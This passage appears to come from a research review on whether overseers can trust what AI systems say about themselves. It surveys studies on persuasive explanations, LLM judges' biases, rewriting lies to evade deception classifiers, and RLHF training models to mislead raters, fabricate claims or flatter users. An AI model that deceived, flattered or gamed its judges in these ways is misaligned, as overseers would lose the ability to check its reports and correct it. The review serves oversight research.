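Kim and colleagues questioned eight groups of ten personas and 63 people. The table shows some of the groups' results on outside facts.

| Group | Turns with a searchable claim | Confirmed claims that evidence refuted | Claims disowned when asked to confirm |
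|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 51% | 5% | 18% |
| Character.ai | 66% | 21% | 10% |
| Human Simulacra | 52% | 11% | 33% |
| Nemotron | 44% | 3% | 14% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| OpenCharacter | 9% | 30% | 77% |

Personas from Character.ai, a commercial chatbot service, made searchable claims more often than people did, but web evidence refuted their claims about four times as often. Simply counting searchable claims would have ranked these personas as more truthful than people. Other personas rarely made false claims because they rarely said anything specific. Four of the five groups that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash made fewer searchable claims than the humans did and had fewer claims refuted. Models evidently differ in how readily they invent details, even before anyone asks them about their conduct.

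One persona gave a website for a tour company, but nobody had registered the address. Another named a master's degree at a real business school that doesn't offer it. A checker who only confirmed that the school existed would have missed this.

The confirmation step has a loophole, because a claim no longer counts against a persona that disowns it. OpenCharacter's personas disowned 77% of their claims. An overseer who uses this method on an agent should keep a record of withdrawn claims, or the agent could avoid being proved wrong by saying it had meant something else.

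The method also can't test everything. Even the humans made a searchable claim in only about half of their turns, because many questions were about their private lives. And the models were playing characters, so their inventions don't show how often they would misreport their own work. Overseers need records of that work to measure this.

### What an overseer can demand and rerun

An overseer can ask an AI system for several kinds of evidence and check each one independently:

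- A log of the commands an agent ran shows whether it executed the code it describes. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because an agent could alter or invent its own.
- The overseer can rerun the agent's tests on a clean copy of the work and add new tests that the agent has never seen.
- If the agent cites a source, the overseer can open it and see whether it supports the claim. A citation that nobody opens may still reassure a reader.
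- A model can predict how it will behave in new cases, and the overseer can then run those cases.

Predictions are useful because they turn a vague description of a model's character into a claim that can turn out to be wrong. An overseer can score each one by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure in 70% of new cases. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it predicts 70% each time and 0.27 if it predicts 95%. A model optimising for the score therefore does best by stating the true rate. A bad prediction doesn't prove dishonesty, though, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models know little about their own behaviour.

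A search of logs can miss incidents if it doesn't cover all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had accessed real systems during tests, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

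It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is some evidence that the search worked, though four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents it would miss.

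### An outsider checks a developer's case for trust

Developers also argue that their models can be trusted, and outsiders can check those arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A critic can accept one claim and reject another, which would not be possible with a general assurance that the risk is low.

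In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence.

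The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. A reader with only the public version could not have made that correction. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and did not examine the underlying data.

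Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback did not change their conclusions. But a veto creates the problem Dye described, because readers who see no review may not know whether one exists.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It received extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

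## How a justification moves the people and models that judge it

The checks described so far work only if somebody carries them out. Judges often just read an answer and decide whether it convinces them, so its wording can matter as much as its truth. Researchers have measured the effect of wording in many experiments, but nearly all test belief in a factual answer or a political position, and very few test whether people believe what an AI says about itself.

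### Explanations win agreement for wrong answers too

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. Participants could open the links, but nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

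| What Theta supplied with its answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Theta's explanations raised participants' agreement with its right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by 4.6. Participants rated the explanations for wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with one. That should worry overseers, because the coding agent with the missing database tables found its error only after the developer challenged it.

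People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The table therefore overstates how readily people accept false answers in general, but comparisons between its rows are still fair.

Explanations made participants slightly more accurate overall, and they would help more if Theta were usually right. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, and participants agreed with its right and wrong answers as often as they did with Theta's, they would be about 63% accurate without explanations and 72% accurate with them. But overseers ask for justifications mainly to find the few bad cases, and participants rejected 17.2% of wrong answers with explanations, compared with 21.8% without them.

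An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar result. In it, 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. The workers relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The assistant sometimes gave reasons for its suggestion, sometimes gave a deliberately false reason, and sometimes said only that it had thought carefully. When participants ranked the responses side by side, they trusted suggestions with reasons more than those with only a claim of careful thought, and they ranked responses with false reasons lower. When they rated each response separately, these differences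 disappeared, and most people said they trusted the assistant whatever it had written. An overseer usually reads one account from one agent, which is closer to rating responses separately.

A model that sets out to deceive may gain even more from explaining itself. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a 2024 preprint, drew on 23,840 judgements by 1,192 participants. An AI system supposed to help them assess information gave honest or deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than either deceptive verdicts alone or honest explanations did. This may be because a deceptive explanation, unlike an honest one, doesn't have to keep to the facts and can include whatever sounds most convincing.

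But trying harder to persuade doesn't always work. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

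None of the explanations made people more accurate, but the neutral ones made them follow the model more often. Much of that increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found their exaggerated language unconvincing. If so, a calm, plausible explanation may reassure an overseer more than an insistent one.

### Explanations that make errors easier to find

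In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by ten points. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, which would explain some of the gap. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for invented or irrelevant sources.

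Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, and with only three of them, the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

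Overseers have good reason to ask a model for specifics. If an agent says it ran 64 tests and later lists 58, the reader can see that something is wrong without opening a log. But a more capable model may make fewer such slips, which would make its false explanations harder to catch this way.

### Persuasion through sheer quantity

Overseers often question a model over several turns, which gives it more chances to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model trying to change their minds. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

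The researchers gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

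Training made a larger difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

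Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Choosing replies with the reward model made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

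A model may make more false claims only because it makes more claims overall, which is how OpenAI explained o3's fabrications. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

At first it was less clear whether AI persuades better than people do. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reported debates involving 820 people. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that a later version of the study, with 900 participants,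 found an increase of 81.2% when GPT-4 had personal details. That corresponds to odds of 1.812 to 1, or GPT-4 winning 64.4% of the debates in which one side was more persuasive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The model was more persuasive whether it was arguing for true or false statements. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). There were few studies to pool, and results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

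Newer models have beaten expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and earned bonuses for changing minds. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of that advantage came from speed and length. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters with several hours of coaching.

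Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The effects faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading gives overseers little protection, because they usually act on a model's answer soon after reading it.

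These studies suggest that overseers should limit how much a model can write in its own defence. A cap of, say, five claims would remove much of the advantage a model gains by writing more, and leave few enough claims for overseers to check. But an honest model would also have less room to mention problems that nobody had asked about.

### Rewriting lies so that they seem true

A liar can also change the style of a false statement while keeping its content. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether people and software could still tell 243 true stories about people's lives from 262 invented ones after a language model rewrote the invented ones to seem true.

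People asked directly whether a story was true did no better than guessing, even before any rewriting. They did a little better when asked only to rate how detailed each story was, since true stories tend to contain more detail. The software was a simple classifier based on the words and short phrases in each story.

In their second experiment, the researchers tailored the rewriting to the judge. For human judges, they told the model that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. For the classifier, they gave the model the ten word stems that most influenced the classifier's decisions, such as "ago" and "recent", along with the classifier's verdict on the original story.

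| Who the rewriting was meant to fool | People rating detail (AUROC) | Classifier (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original stories) | 0.58 | 64% |
| People | 0.50 | 63% |
| The classifier | 0.61 | 51% |

Each kind of rewriting reduced the accuracy of the judge it targeted to chance and left the other judge about as accurate as before. An overseer who announces what makes an account convincing therefore helps a dishonest model write one. Two judges that rely on different signs offer some protection, as long as the model doesn't know about both. However, people were only slightly better than chance before the rewriting, so the experiment is weaker evidence about judges who start with a good method.

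In October 2026, the same group (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues) published a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, using a stronger classifier that was right 78% of the time. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 tried to change the classifier's verdict by rewriting stories that it had judged correctly and with high confidence. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per story and saw the verdict after each one.

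Llama rewrote 90.6% of the lies so that the classifier judged them true, while people managed 52.7%. When the task was to make true stories look like lies, Llama succeeded with only 4.2%, compared with 52.2% for people. Llama's changes made the text look more truthful to the classifier whichever goal it was given. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies still passed as true after one rewrite.

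The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77. It still tended to give lies lower scores than true stories, but most of the lies now scored high enough to pass. An overseer who had examples of rewritten lies could use them to set a stricter threshold, which would catch some of them. The follow-up didn't test whether the rewritten stories would also fool human readers.

A language model writes its reports in its own style from the start, so the paraphrasing result suggests that a text classifier trained on human lies may pass a model's false reports just because a model wrote them. Rewriting a report doesn't change the session log, so it can't defeat a check of the log.

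### AI judges have similar weaknesses

Developers increasingly use models to judge other models, because people can't read everything that agents write. Style influences these judges too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and claims of authority. Most judges were severely biased in many of these ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model for its time, was highly susceptible to several of the biases, and so was a reward model.

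Judges may prefer a longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also cites evidence that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both human and AI judges. An overseer therefore can't assume that tricks that work on human readers will fail on an AI judge.

Labels saying who wrote an answer also influence model judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o and a Gemini model compare pairs of answers, and swapped these labels between them. The judges favoured answers labelled as human over ones labelled as AI, and favoured both over answers of unknown origin. In tests that included an "expert" label, they favoured it over all the others. Swapping labels shifted verdicts by up to 22%. The judges did not openly acknowledge this influence, so their explanations may not reveal the bias.

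AI judges that can run commands and inspect the work themselves should be harder to mislead, but they can still defer to somebody else's opinion after finding the right evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two such judges assessing an agent that had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false message from an earlier screening of the work, presented as an expert's. That judge gave the agent 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave 0.99. This is a single case, and the judge wrongly rejected good work instead of approving bad work.

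*Grounded but Not Immune* also summarises research showing that AI judges give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, and that appeals to authority raise scores even when the judge's instructions warn against them. An agent that writes "I think the migration worked, but I couldn't check the last table" could therefore score lower than one that confidently declares success. None of these studies tested work reports, but the risk is plain enough that overseers should test their own judges with pairs of reports that differ only in how confident they sound.

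Stripping each answer down to plain claims before judging it, as EleutherAI's improved lie detector did, can reduce these effects. In work reports, though, this also removes hedges that the judge needs, such as "I couldn't check the last table."

### Claims that a model makes about itself

In Candussio and colleagues' detective game, one of the few experiments in which people had to decide whether an AI agent was deceiving them, players did only slightly better than chance. Most of the other evidence concerns judgements about facts or politics, and some of it applies better than the rest to judging whether an AI is deceptive.

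Explanations probably have a similar effect when a model is justifying its own conduct. A model can supply reasons for its conduct as easily as for a factual answer, and readers usually know less about the conduct. They may also assume that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea. An explanation can give good reasons for an answer that the model reached in some other way. Similarly, an agent that changes a test may offer a sound argument for the change, and the overseer may mistake that argument for the agent's actual motive.

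The size of the political effects is less likely to carry over. A person discussing immigration policy with a chatbot has little to go on except the arguments, but an overseer can often look at a log. Unlike the participants in these studies, overseers also have professional reasons to be suspicious. Anyone who questions an AI about itself also knows that it is an AI, but it is unclear how much that protects them. One study in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that such labels have not been found to reduce the messages' actual effect.

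In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested a situation closer to an overseer's, because participants also had to judge the model itself. Students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

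| Fifth question | Feedback | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

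Without feedback, the students were about as likely to believe a model that had misled them four times as one that had been right every time. The gap between the two rates, 38% and 48%, could be due to chance. Even with feedback, the consistently wrong model changed most students' minds on questions they were unsure about.

Arguing for the right answer made the model more persuasive only when students had some knowledge to test the argument against. In their first conversations, about questions they felt sure of, the model persuaded 84% of them when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. A student's agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the answer being right. On questions they were unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right, so their agreement was not evidence that the answer was right. An overseer listening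 to a model describe its motives is more like an unsure student, because the overseer has little knowledge to test the description against.

The students were also bad at telling deception from error. The researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Students who received feedback noticed when it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as following instructions to mislead them. If overseers have the same difficulty, they may respond to a lie by correcting the model's information, which would not address why it lied.

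To give reviewers the kind of feedback that helped the students, overseers can check a random sample of reports against the logs, including reports that everyone found convincing, and tell the reviewers which ones were false. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, feedback cut the always-wrong model's success from 48% to 21%. But this kind of feedback requires a known right answer, and a log of an agent's actions may not record the reasons for them.

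## What training does when the judge's approval is the reward

A convincing answer that misleads a judge may harm only that one decision. But if a developer trains the model on the judge's verdicts, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers in future.

### Correctness, approval and the learned reward

Developers want to reward true correctness, meaning whether the answer is right. Establishing this can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Developers can more easily collect human approval, the verdicts of individual judges who are short of time and sometimes mistaken. The model usually trains on a learned reward, an automatic estimate of human approval that typically comes from a reward model.

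*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses these distinctions to explain how training can go wrong. A model may find answers that score well on the learned reward but that people would reject. For example, one summarising model scored well with barely readable text, which anybody could see was bad. The problem is harder to notice when the learned reward has the same weaknesses as the judges, because their approval then rises too, whether or not the answers have become more correct. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because the developers never asked for it.

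### Which way approval pushes a model that misbehaved

Suppose a model has broken a rule and an overseer asks whether it can be trusted. Suppose also that the judges can't see the record, and that they approve 60% of reassurances and 20% of admissions. If each approval earns a reward of 1, a reassurance earns 0.6 on average and an admission 0.2. Training therefore makes reassurance more common, even though the reassurance is false in this case.

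In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of RLHF that maximises reward but penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. This training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the example, this multiplies the odds of a reassurance by e^(0.4*β*).

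Suppose also that trustworthy models initially reassure the overseer 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 50%. The judges see only the words, so they give the same answer the same reward whichever kind of model wrote it.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Trustworthy models reassure | Untrustworthy models reassure | Likelihood ratio of a reassurance | Belief afterwards, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
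| 0 | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 94.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88.1% | 1.13 | 91.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.02 | 90.2% |

An admission would still be strong evidence against a model after this training, but untrustworthy models would hardly ever make one.

The reward has to depend on whether the answer is true. If admissions were simply rewarded more than reassurances, trustworthy models would learn to confess to faults they didn't have, and admissions would become uninformative instead. If judges check a share *c* of reassurances against the log and reject every false one they check, a false reassurance earns 0.6 × (1 − *c*). That is less than the 0.2 for an admission once judges check more than two-thirds of reassurances, while true reassurances still earn 0.6.

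A model that nearly always tells the truth has some protection, because this kind of training can only amplify answers the model already gives. But an untrustworthy model that gives false reassurance 1% of the time before training would do so 7% of the time after training at a strength of 5, and 36% at a strength of 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour false answers, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

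The rate was slightly higher when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This challenge resembles a request for justification, but here the favoured reply is a false admission of error. Training for approval may therefore push a model towards whatever the questioner seems to believe, so that it would reassure a hopeful overseer and confess to a suspicious one.

### Choosing a model by its answers

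Best-of-N sampling can have a similar effect without further training. The system drafts several answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If half of an untrustworthy model's drafts are reassuring, and the reward model always scores those drafts higher, a system that drafts four answers will return a reassuring one 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in experiments, where drafting more answers made agreement with the user's mistake more common if the reward model favoured agreement and rarer if it favoured correction.

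A developer can also select among models by interviewing several and deploying one that explains well why it should be trusted. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much safer than training on the same test. In its example, only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, whose aims match what the developer wants. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, the post estimates that the chance stays near 10%, because training may teach a misaligned model to pass without changing its aims.

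The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the estimate for training is an intuition. Selection works this well only with a good test. In the invented example, reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 before training, so selecting a model that reassures would raise the chance that it is trustworthy from 10% to about 17%. At a ratio of 1.02, the chance would barely rise.

Selection also makes the question less informative. Every model that passes has given the reassuring answer, so the overseer learns almost nothing new by asking the deployed model the same question again. The post acknowledges that developers usually let earlier scores guide what they try next, which makes selection more like training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that how well a developer can measure alignment later depends on which measures it leaves out of training. Overseers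 therefore have reason to keep some questions out of both training and model selection.

### A test with human judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at being right. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024.

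For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because human evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

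The researchers then had people judge the model's answers from before and after training, using 250 questions from each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew the language well had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

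| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. Evaluators spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the original's, and slightly longer in the programming task, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

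The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's were more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers, and it contradicted itself less than the original, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

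The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more correct, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than under the original rewards. In the reading task, the control model's arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. These results suggest the imperfect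 reward, not reinforcement learning in general, made the models more misleading.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and raised serious doubts about how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary RLHF.

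Chandna and colleagues' main objection is that neither reward model in the reading task was given the passage, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The model in training rarely got enough of the passage either, because the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by making a guess more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

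They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Missing text cannot be the whole explanation. In the original setup, the model's accuracy fell as its reward rose. That didn't happen when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, though the model learned little. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore account for part of the difference. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, whose code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense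 code.

The original researchers replied in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages or the cuts.

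The critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But the experiment still shows that when the reward depends on how convincing an argument is and not on the facts, training can lead real people to approve more wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them.

Many justification requests put the judge in the same position, since a judge reading a model's account of its motives has no passage to check it against. The comparison is less close for the model being trained, because an agent usually has some record of what it did and so, unlike the reading model, could often give the right answer.

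### Assistants trained to please shoppers

Another set of experiments avoided that problem because the model had the relevant facts and its rater didn't. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a shopper who could see prices but had to ask an assistant about products' features. The researchers trained small Llama models as the assistant, using the shopper's ratings at the end of each conversation.

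As training went on, satisfaction rose but the shopper's purchases got worse. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase at −1, no purchase at 0, and a suitable one at up to 1, depending on its price. The average eventually fell below zero, so the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did.

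In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then measured how this training had affected the assistants' honesty. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded whether it said the product had the feature the shopper wanted. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
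|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If we compare only products that had the feature with products that lacked it, the likelihood ratio of the claim fell from about 7.4 before training to 1.4 afterwards. A shopper who began at 50% should have raised that to 88% on seeing the claim before training, but only to 59% afterwards. This is the same decline as in the invented example, though it was measured on statements about products rather than about the model itself.

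The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They found that its claims to shoppers had become less closely tied to those beliefs, so many of the false claims were closer to lies than to mistakes.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more common. An assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. After training, paltering harmed the shopper's choices nearly twice as much as before. An overseer who checked each claim separately could miss it, because every claim would be true.

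The timing of the ratings made a large difference. *RLHS* also trained assistants on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning what the purchase was like. Satisfaction and the quality of purchases then rose together, and these assistants also did better in a study with real users. The equivalent for justification requests would be to rate an agent's account only after comparing it with the log.

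These were small models and the shopper was simulated, so the figures can't predict how much a current commercial model would change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated users. It reports that a model trained to maximise positive feedback has an incentive to deceive or manipulate users vulnerable to such tactics, even if other users would object.

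### OpenAI's flattering update

A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, the company described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

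OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

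The decision to release the update is also a real case of choosing a model by approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reactions. Its pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company later said it would add one and would let concerns about honesty and other behaviour block a release even when users reacted well.

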